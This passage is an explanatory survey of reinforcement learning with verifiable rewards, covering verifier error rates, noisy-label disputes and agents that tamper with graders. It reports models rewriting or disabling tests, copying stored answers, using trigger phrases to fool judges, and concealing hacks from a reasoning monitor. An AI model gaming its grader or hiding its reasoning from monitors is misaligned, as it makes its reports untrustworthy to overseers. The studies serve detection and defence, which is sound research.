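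People often face this conflict without AI. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food and then asks it to order some. Her first request gives the assistant permission to overrule her later self, but she may have changed her mind for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues note that people generally help one another acceptably without a theory that settles such cases, and they are cautiously optimistic that AI assistants could do the same.

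## Imperfect verifiers and the dispute over noisy rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on a verifier's marks of 1 or 0 instead of people's ratings. Much of its appeal was that flattery, which can win a user's approval, can't make a wrong sum match an answer key. But verifiers make mistakes too, and since 2025 researchers have disagreed about how much harm those mistakes do.

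### Why verifiers seemed hard to game

A verifier for mathematics extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with an answer key. A verifier for code runs the program against unit tests. Neither needs a reward model trained on human choices. Such a model's scores become unreliable as the policy moves away from the training data. DeepSeek chose rule-based rewards for its R1 model partly because they resist reward hacking. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, notes that the developers of one training method described exact matching as unhackable. An earlier survey argued that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

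That argument holds for the property the program checks. No model can get a compiler to accept code that doesn't compile. But developers want code that works, and compiling is only a proxy for that. Even Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, only confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

### How often verifiers are wrong

Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers, such as 0.5 when the key has 1/2. According to the survey, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule-based checkers accept are right, but the checkers reject 7% to 14% of right answers on average. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of right answers. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Small differences in settings can greatly change how many right answers a checker accepts. Four configurations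 of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same mathematically equivalent rewrites of the key.

Unit tests more often accept wrong programs, because they cover only a few inputs. The original tests of MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, accept 15.3% of the base-model programs that a larger test suite rejects, though only about half of those accepted programs turned out to be wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, an attacker allowed repeated attempts found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks. Asking a language model to write better tests can produce tests that reject correct programs. In one study, 61.9% of such tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

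Language models that act as judges also tend to accept too much, though not always. These three verifiers show how much the two error rates can differ. The last column is Youden's index, J = 1 − FPR − FNR, calculated from them:

| Verifier | False positive rate (FPR) | False negative rate (FNR) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
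| AceMath-7B reward model on calibration data | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

Suppose a model solves 10% of its problems and the judge in the second row marks its answers. The judge correctly accepts 8.4% of all answers and wrongly accepts 30.2%, so 78% of the rewards go to wrong answers. Training can still improve the model, because a right answer is more likely to be rewarded than a wrong one.

Some judges are also easy to fool. In one study, researchers gave judges responses that consisted of a single symbol or a generic opening such as "Thought Process:". On average, o1 wrongly accepted 6.0% of them and GPT-4o 14.6%, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% and Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6%. These models date from 2024, and larger judges were not reliably harder to fool. Judges also make similar mistakes, so combining them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Another study estimated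 that nine frontier judges were worth about two independent votes.

### Large gains from wrong and random rewards

In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning could improve a model's accuracy even when the rewards were unrelated to correctness or mostly wrong. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Training on answer keys that were supposedly all wrong came within 5 points of training on correct ones.

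The gains from random rewards mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. *Checking the Checkers* sets out three competing explanations:

- Clipping may amplify what the model already tends to do. With a clipping range of 0.2, training stops rewarding a token with a probability of 0.01 once it reaches 0.012. A token with a probability of 0.9 never meets that limit, because it would have to exceed 1. Shao and colleagues argued that this favoured the code-style reasoning that Qwen already used.
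- Qwen may have seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- The gains may depend on the model's strength. A third group calculated that the clipping effect was too small to teach anything, and found gains in models outside the Qwen family as well.

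The survey describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models. In any case, random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so they can't have taught Qwen any mathematics and could only have changed how often it used what it had already learned.

### Many of the wrong labels were right

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined the supposedly wrong answer keys, which Shao's team had taken from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failed attempts. In a first sample of 20, eight were correct. Some were valid answers to problems where the original key listed only one of several, and others were equivalent to the key but in a form the checker didn't recognise.

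Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list all valid answers to each problem. They then used a symbolic checker, a second language model and manual checks to find labels that matched those answers. They removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems. They found no misjudged labels among the last 100 they checked by hand.

They then trained the same model on the cleaned set. On MATH-500, its accuracy was 9.0 points lower than that of a model trained on correct labels. The gap was 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 points on AMC, another competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. With repeated attempts, it solved fewer problems than the base model.

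The roughly 2,500 removed labels may have been enough to teach the model a good deal. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that training on eight problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.7 points. Correct labels therefore plausibly produced much of the gain that Shao's team had attributed to wrong ones, though this has not been proven.

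Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of ordinary human mistakes. They sampled 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found that 372 needed correction. The five base models they tested were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

### Experiments in which noise did little harm

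In 2025 Ang Lv and colleagues found that training could tolerate a lot of noise. When they reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. When they reversed the rewards on half the questions, the model learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B tolerated less noise and collapsed at 30%.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write Python programs for MBPP. The model wrote a group of answers to each question, and the researchers reversed all the test results in some groups. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average validation reward stayed within 1 point of the 0.890 reached without noise. At 30% it was 2 points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially. The 95% confidence interval for the change in reward at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points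 to a gain of 1.8, so the experiment does not establish a safe level of noise.

The distribution of errors mattered as well as their number. Reversing the marks on 10% of individual answers lowered the best reward from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing every mark in 10% of groups lowered it only to 0.891. Suppose one answer in a group of eight is right. If each mark has a 10% chance of being wrong, the verifier accepts an average of 0.7 wrong answers and 0.9 right ones per group. If all the marks in a group are instead reversed together 10% of the time, 90% of groups contain no errors.

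Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language-model judges. The best reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, the true reward later fell while the judge's scores rose. Each result comes from one run.

### Why learning follows the sign of J

Rad and colleagues derived a rule for when noisy marks still improve a model trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Let c be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. A right answer receives an average mark of 1 − FNR and a wrong answer an average mark of FPR. GRPO subtracts the group's mean mark from both and divides by the standard deviation σ. In a large group, the average advantage of right answers over wrong ones is therefore

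(1 − FNR − FPR) / σ = J / σ

Now let z measure the model's preference for the right answer, with c = 1/(1 + e^−z). The derivative of the log-probability with respect to z is 1 − c for a right answer and −c for a wrong one. Weighting each by how often it occurs gives the average push on z:

c(1 − c) A(right) − (1 − c)c A(wrong) = c(1 − c) J / σ

A small change in z changes c by c(1 − c) times as much. With a learning rate η, the result is

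dc/dt = η (J / σ) [ c(1 − c) ]²

where σ = √(q(1 − q)) and q = FPR + Jc is the share of answers the verifier accepts. Everything except J is positive when c is between 0 and 1, so accuracy rises if J is positive and falls if J is negative. With a perfect verifier, σ is √(c(1 − c)) and the formula becomes the one in the section on exploration.

If a model answers a question correctly half the time, its accuracy rises at a rate of 0.125η under a perfect verifier. With an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10%, right answers receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.2, so J is 0.7 and accuracy rises at a rate of 0.088η. With an FPR of 60% and an FNR of 50%, right answers average 0.5 and wrong ones 0.6, so J is −0.1 and accuracy falls at a rate of 0.013η. Both of these noisy verifiers accept 55% of the answers, so a developer who saw only the average reward could not tell them apart.

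Rad and colleagues tested the rule by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, with five runs per setting. The model's accuracy before training was 12.8%.

| FPR | FNR | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of change fits the rule, but the collapse is larger than the formula predicts, since J = −0.1 should produce only a slow decline. One possible reason is that answers became longer and hit the length limit, where they automatically scored 0. This would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

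The formula also helps explain why false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. Suppose a model solves a hard question 1% of the time. With J = 0.7, it learns at 84% of the normal speed if all the verifier's errors are false negatives, but only 15% if they are all false positives. False positives make the rewards vary more, so GRPO divides the difference between right and wrong answers by a larger number. Once the model answers correctly almost every time, the order reverses and false negatives slow learning more.

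In theory, random errors with a positive J only delay learning. Two epochs of training were too short to test this, because accuracy was still rising. With a KL penalty, the theory predicts that training settles where the push from the reward balances the pull towards the original model, so a smaller J weakens the push and lowers final accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* uses this to help explain a 2025 study in which random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. That study used a KL penalty and a fixed training budget, without clipping.

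### A wrong answer key can reverse J on one question

The rule above assumes that errors occur at the same rates on every question. A wrong answer key breaks this assumption. On that question the verifier rejects every right answer, so FNR is 100% and

J = 1 − FPR − 1 = −FPR

FPR is now the share of wrong answers that match the wrong key. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, the answer in the wrong key 40% and other wrong answers 30%. Then FPR is 0.4/0.7, or 57%, and J is −0.57. GRPO gives the answer in the key an advantage of +1.22 and the right answer −0.82.

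If one key in ten is wrong in this way and the model behaves the same on every question, the overall FNR is 10%, the overall FPR is 5.7% and the average J is 0.84. The verifier looks good on average, but it trains the model to prefer a particular wrong answer on a tenth of the questions.

Applying the rule to single questions is an inference, not a published result, but it fits what Zhu and Kang observed. Their wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, so the model was likely to repeat those mistakes and be rewarded for them. Its average training reward was about 2.5 times as high with wrong labels as with correct ones. Accuracy across five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

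It also helps to explain the small losses in the MBPP experiments. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model returned to a question, so with 20% of groups reversed, a question's marks were correct four times out of five and its long-run J was 0.6. A wrong answer key, by contrast, gives the same wrong marks every time. Zhu and Kang similarly argue that the random reversals in Lv's experiments are a poor model of the fixed, rule-based verifiers developers typically use.

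### Corrections inside GRPO

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed two corrections for known error rates. One, the backward correction, replaces each mark with (mark − FPR)/J, the unbiased reward from the section on corrupted signals.

This correction has no effect in GRPO if developers apply it to the marks before normalisation, because subtracting the mean cancels the shift and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor 1/J. In the earlier example, with an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, marks of 1 and 0 became 1.29 and −0.14. If the verifier accepts two of eight answers, the corrected rewards have a mean of 0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.62. Accepted answers then get an advantage of (1.29 − 0.21)/0.62, or about 1.73, the same as without the correction. Cai and colleagues therefore pass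 the corrected values directly to the training objective in place of the normalised advantages.

Dividing by a small J still magnifies noise, so they also developed a forward correction that needs only the false negative rate. It gives each accepted answer a weight of FNR and each rejected answer a weight of FNR − 1. With the same error rates as before, these are 0.2 and −0.8, and the average weights are:

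- Right answers: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0
- Wrong answers: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.7

On average, training lowers the probability of wrong answers and has no direct effect on right ones. Right answers still become more likely because the probabilities must add up to 1.

To estimate FNR during training, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of rejected answers to a small second verifier. Suppose the rule-based checker accepts 300 answers and rejects 700, and the second verifier accepts six of the 70 rejected answers sampled. This suggests about 60 false negatives in total, so the estimated FNR is 60/360, or 17%. The estimate assumes that the second verifier is right and that the rule-based checker accepts no wrong answers.

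With real verifiers, this method raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over plain rule-based rewards. Training directly on a language-model judge's rewards gave lower accuracy than training on the rule-based rewards for all four models tested. It lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 12.6% to 8.7%.

Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true noise rates and still found no consistent benefit when half the labels were wrong. This is because a correction that uses the same positive J for every question can change the size of the weights but not which answer to a question is preferred. If the overall FNR is 50%, for example, accepted answers get a weight of 0.5 and rejected ones −0.5, so on a question with a wrong key, the answer in the key always gets 0.5 and the right answer −0.5. Reversing that preference would require knowing which keys are wrong,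 and a developer who knew that could fix or remove them instead.

The other methods they tested, including different clipping rules and sampling schemes, didn't help much either. All trailed GRPO with clean labels by 3.1 to 7.3 points.

### False positives that a model can learn to trigger

In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, described in the section on corrupted rewards, models learned to trigger false positives by writing particular words. *Checking the Checkers* reports final accuracies of 85.6% with an exact verifier, 64.3% with the "Certainly" trigger and 0.6% with the "python" trigger.

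The damage depended on how often the model used the trigger at the start and how much reward it gained by doing so. A trigger that worked only half the time gained too little reward for the model to adopt it. Suppose a model gets 60% of its ordinary answers right but only 5% of those in which it writes code. If the verifier accepts all code, writing code raises the average reward from 0.60 to 1. If the verifier wrongly accepts only half of the bad code, the average reward for code is about 0.52, so ordinary answers still earn more.

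The sign of J doesn't predict these collapses. The verifier still accepts every right answer, so FNR is 0 and J = 1 − FPR, which cannot be negative. But J compares right answers with the average wrong answer, while the model can learn to produce mostly the wrong answers that earn full reward.

Rad and colleagues show that when several correct answers all earn a reward, GRPO tends to strengthen the one that was initially most common until it drives out the others. If the same applies to everything the verifier accepts, it can explain a collapse. Suppose 20% of answers are right, 30% are wrong but accepted because they contain a trigger, and the rest are wrong and rejected. Under their equations, the shares of right and triggered answers both grow at first, but the triggered share grows faster. The share of right answers peaks at a little under 30% and then falls, even though J stays positive.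 This is again an inference from their model. The survey lists a theory of exploitable errors under GRPO as an open problem.

Models also find verifier errors that nobody planted. In a 2026 study by Lukas Helff and colleagues, models had to work out a general rule from labelled examples, but the verifier checked only whether the answer gave the right labels. Suppose three of ten blocks are labelled "yes" because they are red. An answer that lists those three blocks passes, and so does the rule "red blocks". The models learned to list the examples, in one case on up to 74% of hard tasks. True performance stalled from about step 250 while the verifier's reward kept rising. A stricter verifier, which also tested answers on an equivalent version of the task with different names, kept the reward close to true performance.

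Model judges have failed in similar ways. In one experiment, generic openings could fool the judge, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Retraining the judge on the tricks it had missed prevented these collapses, but a new search still found tokens that fooled retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

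### Verifiers that become less accurate during training

A verifier's error rates depend on the answers it checks, so they can change even if the verifier doesn't. Suppose a model produces 100 wrong answers and the verifier accepts ten of them, a false positive rate of 10%. Training then removes 80 of the 90 rejected answers. Ten accepted and ten rejected wrong answers remain, so the false positive rate is now 50%. The rate rose because training removed mistakes that the verifier could detect, even though the model didn't find a new way to fool it.

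Stronger models also make mistakes that are harder to spot. In one study of a verifier that had no answer key, the share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them became stronger. It also rejected 49% of right answers on hard problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest. If a verifier accepted 83% of wrong answers and only 51% of right ones on the same questions, J would be −0.32 and training would make the model worse. The study did not measure both rates on the same questions, and it involved no reinforcement learning.

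In some training runs, reward errors became more common as training went on. In one run, where a model learned from its own majority vote instead of an answer key, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. When a weak judge graded medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that didn't deserve credit rose from 39% to 65%. But in a study that trained on MBPP's incomplete tests, the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps, and accuracy on new problems was unaffected.

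*Checking the Checkers* therefore recommends measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. Error rates measured on a fixed set of old answers are weak evidence of how often the verifier errs on answers the model has since learned to write.

### How much the type of error explains

The survey argues that most of the apparent contradictions disappear once studies are grouped by type of error. Comparing individual results with the sign of J supports this only in part:

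| Experiment | J | What the sign of J predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, 40% of questions reversed | 0.2 | Slower learning | 72.0%, against 75.9% without noise |
| Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, 30% reversed | 0.4 | Slower learning | Collapse |
| Zhu and Kang, all labels wrong | Zero or below | No gain or a decline | Slightly above the base model with one attempt, below it with more |
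| Cai and colleagues, more false negatives for some answer formats | 0.35 to 0.75 | Slower learning | Fell from 20.3% to 17.6% |
| Egashira and colleagues, "python" accepted | 0 or above | No decline | 0.6% |

The small gain from entirely wrong labels probably comes from the model learning the answer format. Even with a wrong answer key, the checker rejects answers it can't parse, so training still teaches the model to put its answer in the box. Cai and colleagues' result is harder to explain, because J was positive for every format, yet the model became less accurate until they applied a correction. Both of their corrections raised its accuracy above 31%, although the errors did not fit the assumptions behind either correction.

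Lv's results with Qwen and Llama differ because of the model, not the type of error. Rahman and colleagues studied this difference by corrupting up to 90% of the labels in mathematics, science and graph problems. Qwen models could still generalise from noisy labels in mathematics and science, which their pretraining covered well. On graph problems, which are rarer in training data, Qwen's performance on new problems got worse once half the labels were wrong. The same happened to Llama in mathematics, even though its training reward was almost as high with wrong labels as with correct ones, which suggests that it was memorising the labels.

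The two families also learned at different speeds. When trained on eight mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B came close to its maximum reward after 55 steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 and improved much more on new problems. Llama's answers were more varied, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain the difference. But its reasoning often failed to support its final answers. After Rahman and colleagues gave the Llama base model further pretraining on mathematics and then trained it on worked reasoning, it learned from noisy rewards, which it had previously failed to do.

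Noise tolerance measured on one model may therefore not apply to another. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters.

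## Agents that tamper with their graders, and the limits of detection

A model that cannot alter its verifier can only learn to exploit errors the verifier already has. But language-model agents now edit files, run programs and search the web, and their verifier often runs on the same machine, where they can change it to raise their reward. *Checking the Checkers* treats an agent's access to its verifier as a separate source of verifier error, alongside wrong answer keys, faulty answer extraction and faulty checks. Wang and colleagues regard tampering with tests, tools or logs as the most advanced level of reward hacking.

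### When the grader is part of the environment

If the agent can edit the grader, the grader's code is part of the state, and a Markov decision process doesn't make any part of the state off-limits to the agent. Suppose an agent solves 30% of its tasks, but could use one task to alter the grader so that every later answer passes. Over H tasks, honest work earns 0.3H on average and tampering earns H − 1, so tampering earns more whenever there are at least two tasks. Developers can remove this delayed gain by resetting the grader before each task. But if the agent can alter the grader and submit its answer within the same task, tampering increases reward even for a learner that considers only the current task.

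More thorough tests don't help if the agent can replace them. A single method of tampering may also work on every task, while each task needs its own correct solution, so the incentive to tamper is greatest on hard tasks.

DeepMind's grid worlds include a simple case in which the agent alters the grader's inputs. The agent should water tomatoes, but stepping on one tile makes them all look watered. Çağatan and Zhao found that GPT-5-mini, without training on the task, averaged 13.3 in observed reward and 3.4 in hidden reward. A Qwen3 model scored 5.0 on both, so it showed no sign of this exploit, but it also watered few tomatoes.

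An agent can also get a good hidden score by accident. In another world, the designer wants the agent to accept being shut down when it crosses a certain tile. A Qwen3 reasoning model scored close to the maximum because it misidentified the tile as an object to collect and walked into it. This score is poor evidence of what the model would do if it identified the tile correctly.

### Models with write access to their tests

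*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which the model can tamper with its grader and the true reward is easy to compute. The model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It receives the problem and the test program as text, and returns edited versions of both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned tests pass, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. A response is a hack if it earns the proxy reward without earning the true one.

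The researchers trained eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on the proxy reward. Two learned to hack, and the other six improved at the task. The researchers then fine-tuned these six on every solution by OpenAI's o4-mini that passed the tests, roughly 15,600 in total. About 1.2% of these solutions, fewer than 200, were hacks.

After this fine-tuning, two of the six models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, hacked in 80% to 90% of responses at their peak during reinforcement learning, and their true reward fell. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly hacked at all, and two smaller models stayed below 20%. A few bad examples can therefore be enough to start the hacking, but some models are much more susceptible than others.

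The examples also influenced how the models hacked. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B disabled the check, as o4-mini had sometimes done. A 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to hack without examples instead left the check in place and changed the problem to one it could solve. When the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data, Qwen2.5-7B's hacking stayed near zero and its true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any remedy they tried.

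In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) studied how reward hacking develops during training. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard programming problems with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). A program received a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. The models could rewrite the tests, although the prompt never asked them to.

All five runs of each model went through the same three phases. For about the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their programs usually failed the new tests too. For the next 15 steps or so, they mostly tried to solve the problems. Then they went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that any program would pass.

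The rewards explain this sequence. Suppose every program compiles and 15% of honest attempts pass. Honest attempts then receive an average reward of 0.5 + 0.15 × 3 = 0.95. Tampering that works 5% of the time averages 0.65, so training favours honest work. Once tampering works 95% of the time, it averages 3.35, and training favours tampering. Consistent with this, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking when the problems were easier, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, still did. Hacking also returned sooner when the researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update.

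After training, Phi-4-mini hacked on 99.9% of test problems and Llama on 78.9%. When the researchers removed access to the tests, the models solved only 1.2% and 1.9% of problems, compared with 15.2% and 6.8% for the same models trained without write access. Wu and Tang deliberately gave the models write access and do not claim that production systems are usually set up this way.

### Tampering outside controlled experiments

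METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in June 2025 that recent models were hacking its evaluations by altering how the grader measured their work or by finding answers it had stored. OpenAI's o3 did this in about 30% of runs on a set of research tasks, but in under 1% of runs on a larger and more varied set. METR suggested that the rates differed partly because the research tasks showed the model the full scoring code. After one such hack, METR asked o3 ten times whether its solution matched what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. Misunderstanding the task is therefore unlikely to explain this hacking, though it explained part of the apparent hacking in the grid worlds.

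Developers report hacking during training as well as in evaluations. According to *Maco-RL* (November 2026), models found copies of reference solutions in their working environments and used them to earn reward. A check for altered test files would miss this, because copying an answer does not change the grader. The developers removed the copies. They also isolated and restored the test files so that an agent's edits could not affect the score.

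*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes grading each submission in a separate environment, so that changes the agent makes to its own environment don't carry over into the grader. The agent can still exploit gaps in the tests, so another model examines submissions that pass, and those it classifies as hacks receive no reward.

### What the training record cannot reveal

In Countdown-Code, a program can detect every hack by comparing the files before and after the model's response. This works because the developers know which edits are forbidden. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) asked what a detector could identify from the training record alone, meaning the prompts, the responses, the verifier's marks and anything computed from them.

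Suppose a verifier accepts answers A and B to a question and rejects all others, but only one of the two is correct. Compare training in a world where A is correct with training in a world where B is. The verifier marks both answers 1 in either world. If both runs start from the same weights and use the same random draws, the model samples the same answers, receives the same marks and makes the same update at every step. The two training records are therefore identical, including every weight and gradient.

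A detector that uses only the record will label A the same way in both worlds, so it will be wrong in one of them. Even if it guesses at random, its error rate is at least 50% in one of the worlds. It also can't determine whether there are any errors, because the record is the same in a third world where A and B are both correct. The detector therefore raises an alarm as often in that world as in the first two.

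The same swap shows that no remedy is guaranteed to work. An update that makes B less likely without making A less likely is right in the first world and wrong in the second. A KL penalty can't resolve this, because it limits how far the policy moves but uses no information about which accepted answers are correct. The argument is similar to the no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards, but here the verifier's only errors are false positives.

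The result covers methods that must work regardless of which accepted answers are correct, so it doesn't show that every monitor fails. A person or model that understands the question may recognise that B is wrong. This would rule out the world with swapped labels, which more marks from the same verifier can't do.

### When accepted errors crowd out correct answers

Moya and colleagues call a wrong answer that the verifier accepts a hack, whether or not the model tampered with anything. They derived a condition for when hacks make up a growing share of accepted answers. It adds two effects:

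- Hack bias always favours hacks or is zero. It is stronger when hacks already make up a larger share of accepted answers, because more of the reward then reinforces them.
- Leakage arises because the same weights affect all answers. It is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. It is negative if those changes favour correct answers over hacks.

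The share of hacks grows when the sum of these effects is positive. The simplest case has one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, each with its own adjustable score. If hacks make up a share q of accepted answers, hack bias is 2q and leakage is −1, so the share grows only if it is already above one half. In a neural network, the threshold may be higher or lower and can change during training.

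Correct answers can become more common even as hacks make up a larger share of accepted answers. Suppose the verifier accepts 40% of answers and 30% of those are hacks, so 28% of all answers are correct. If acceptance rises to 60% and the share of hacks to 40%, then 36% of all answers are correct. If acceptance then reaches 70% and the share of hacks 55%, only 31.5% are correct. A developer who tracks only the acceptance rate would see it rise throughout and miss the drop in correct answers.

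Moya and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated bandit problem. The verifier's reward rose whether hacks made up 10%, 30% or 50% of accepted answers at the start. Correctness rose at 10%, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%.

### Auditing a sample of accepted answers

An audit checks whether an answer the verifier accepted is really correct, which supplies information that the verifier's marks do not contain. Moya and colleagues' method, projected audit correction, estimates which change to the weights would make the hacks that audits found more likely, then moves the weights in the opposite direction.

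On its own, this push can also make correct answers less likely, as it did at first in one simulation. The method therefore removes the part of the push that would change the acceptance rate. Suppose 40% of answers are correct and 30% are hacks, and all of these are accepted, so the acceptance rate is 70%. If the push lowers the share of hacks by 5 points without changing the acceptance rate, the share of correct answers must rise by 5 points.

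The researchers tested this on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, so copying the hint earned the reward. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter of them.

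The mathematical guarantee requires more than the experiment did:

- The verifier accepts every correct answer and does not change.
- Training follows the exact gradient of the reward.
- The audits cover every hack the model might produce, and their labels are right.
- The correction is strong enough to outweigh the reward's pull towards hacks.

The experiment used sampled gradients and still worked with partial audits, but it tested only a small model and one artificial loophole, and hacks made up 30% of the fine-tuning examples. If only one accepted answer in 1,000 were a hack, 1,000 random audits would find about one. To compensate for partial auditing, the method can divide each audited hack's contribution by its chance of being selected. A hack with a 25% chance then counts four times, but one with a 1% chance counts 100 times, which makes the correction very noisy.

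### Penalising hacks that a monitor can see

The reasoning that many models write before they act can also help detect tampering. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a reasoning model that had learned to hack programming tasks. A monitor based on GPT-4o caught 95% of the hacks with access to the model's reasoning, and 60% with access to only its actions and outputs.

The researchers then penalised the model when the monitor detected a hack. With enough of this pressure, the model kept hacking at a high rate but no longer revealed it in its reasoning. The penalty made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. Suppose an undetected hack earns 1, a detected hack earns 0, and an honest attempt earns 0.3 on average. If a hack the model describes openly has a 95% chance of detection, it earns 0.05 on average, while a hack it doesn't mention, with a 10% chance of detection, earns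 0.9. Baker and colleagues therefore advised developers not to train strongly against what the monitor finds in a model's reasoning, so that the reasoning remains useful for monitoring.

Wu and Tang's method looks at the model's internal activations instead. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they described taking a shortcut, and used the average difference in activations to define a "shortcut" direction. Hacks usually scored higher along this direction than other responses. During training, the method reduces the reward of responses that score above their group's average. The researchers compared it with a penalty based on the judgement of another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5:

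| Training condition | Phi-4-mini: hacked | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacked | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write access, no penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Write access, judge's penalty | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Write access, activation penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No write access | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Both penalties helped, but removing write access worked better. Training could in principle produce hacks that score low along the shortcut direction, just as it produced hacks that Baker's monitor could not detect. Wu and Tang trained for only 200 steps, which is too few to rule this out.

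A penalty is safer when the detector is hard to evade. In Countdown-Code, penalizing hacks that can be detected by comparing files brought Qwen2.5-7B's hacking below 20%, while its true reward kept improving. Telling the model not to tamper reduced hacking faster but harmed its performance more. With the stricter of two warnings, its true reward fell to zero.

### Constraining the direction of updates

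In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent hacking without detecting individual hacks. They noticed that the main direction of weight change stayed fairly steady in a clean training run but shifted much more in a run that led to hacking. Their method briefly trains the model on clean examples, identifies the main directions in which the weights change, and confines reinforcement learning to those directions. The method does not contradict Moya and colleagues' result, because the clean examples provide outside information about correctness.

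Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt, and measured the true reward on problems without the loophole. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the true reward peaked at 0.51 and fell to zero after two passes through the data. When updates were confined to one, five or ten directions, the true reward was still between 0.51 and 0.53.

The limit may only delay hacking, not prevent it. The versions with five and ten directions avoided hacking until about step 200, and the stated batch size implies that two passes take about 190 steps. The version with one direction had not reached the hacking stage by step 400, but such a tight limit may also restrict what the model can learn. Deng and colleagues call the work preliminary and tested only one model.

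### Misbehaviour that spreads

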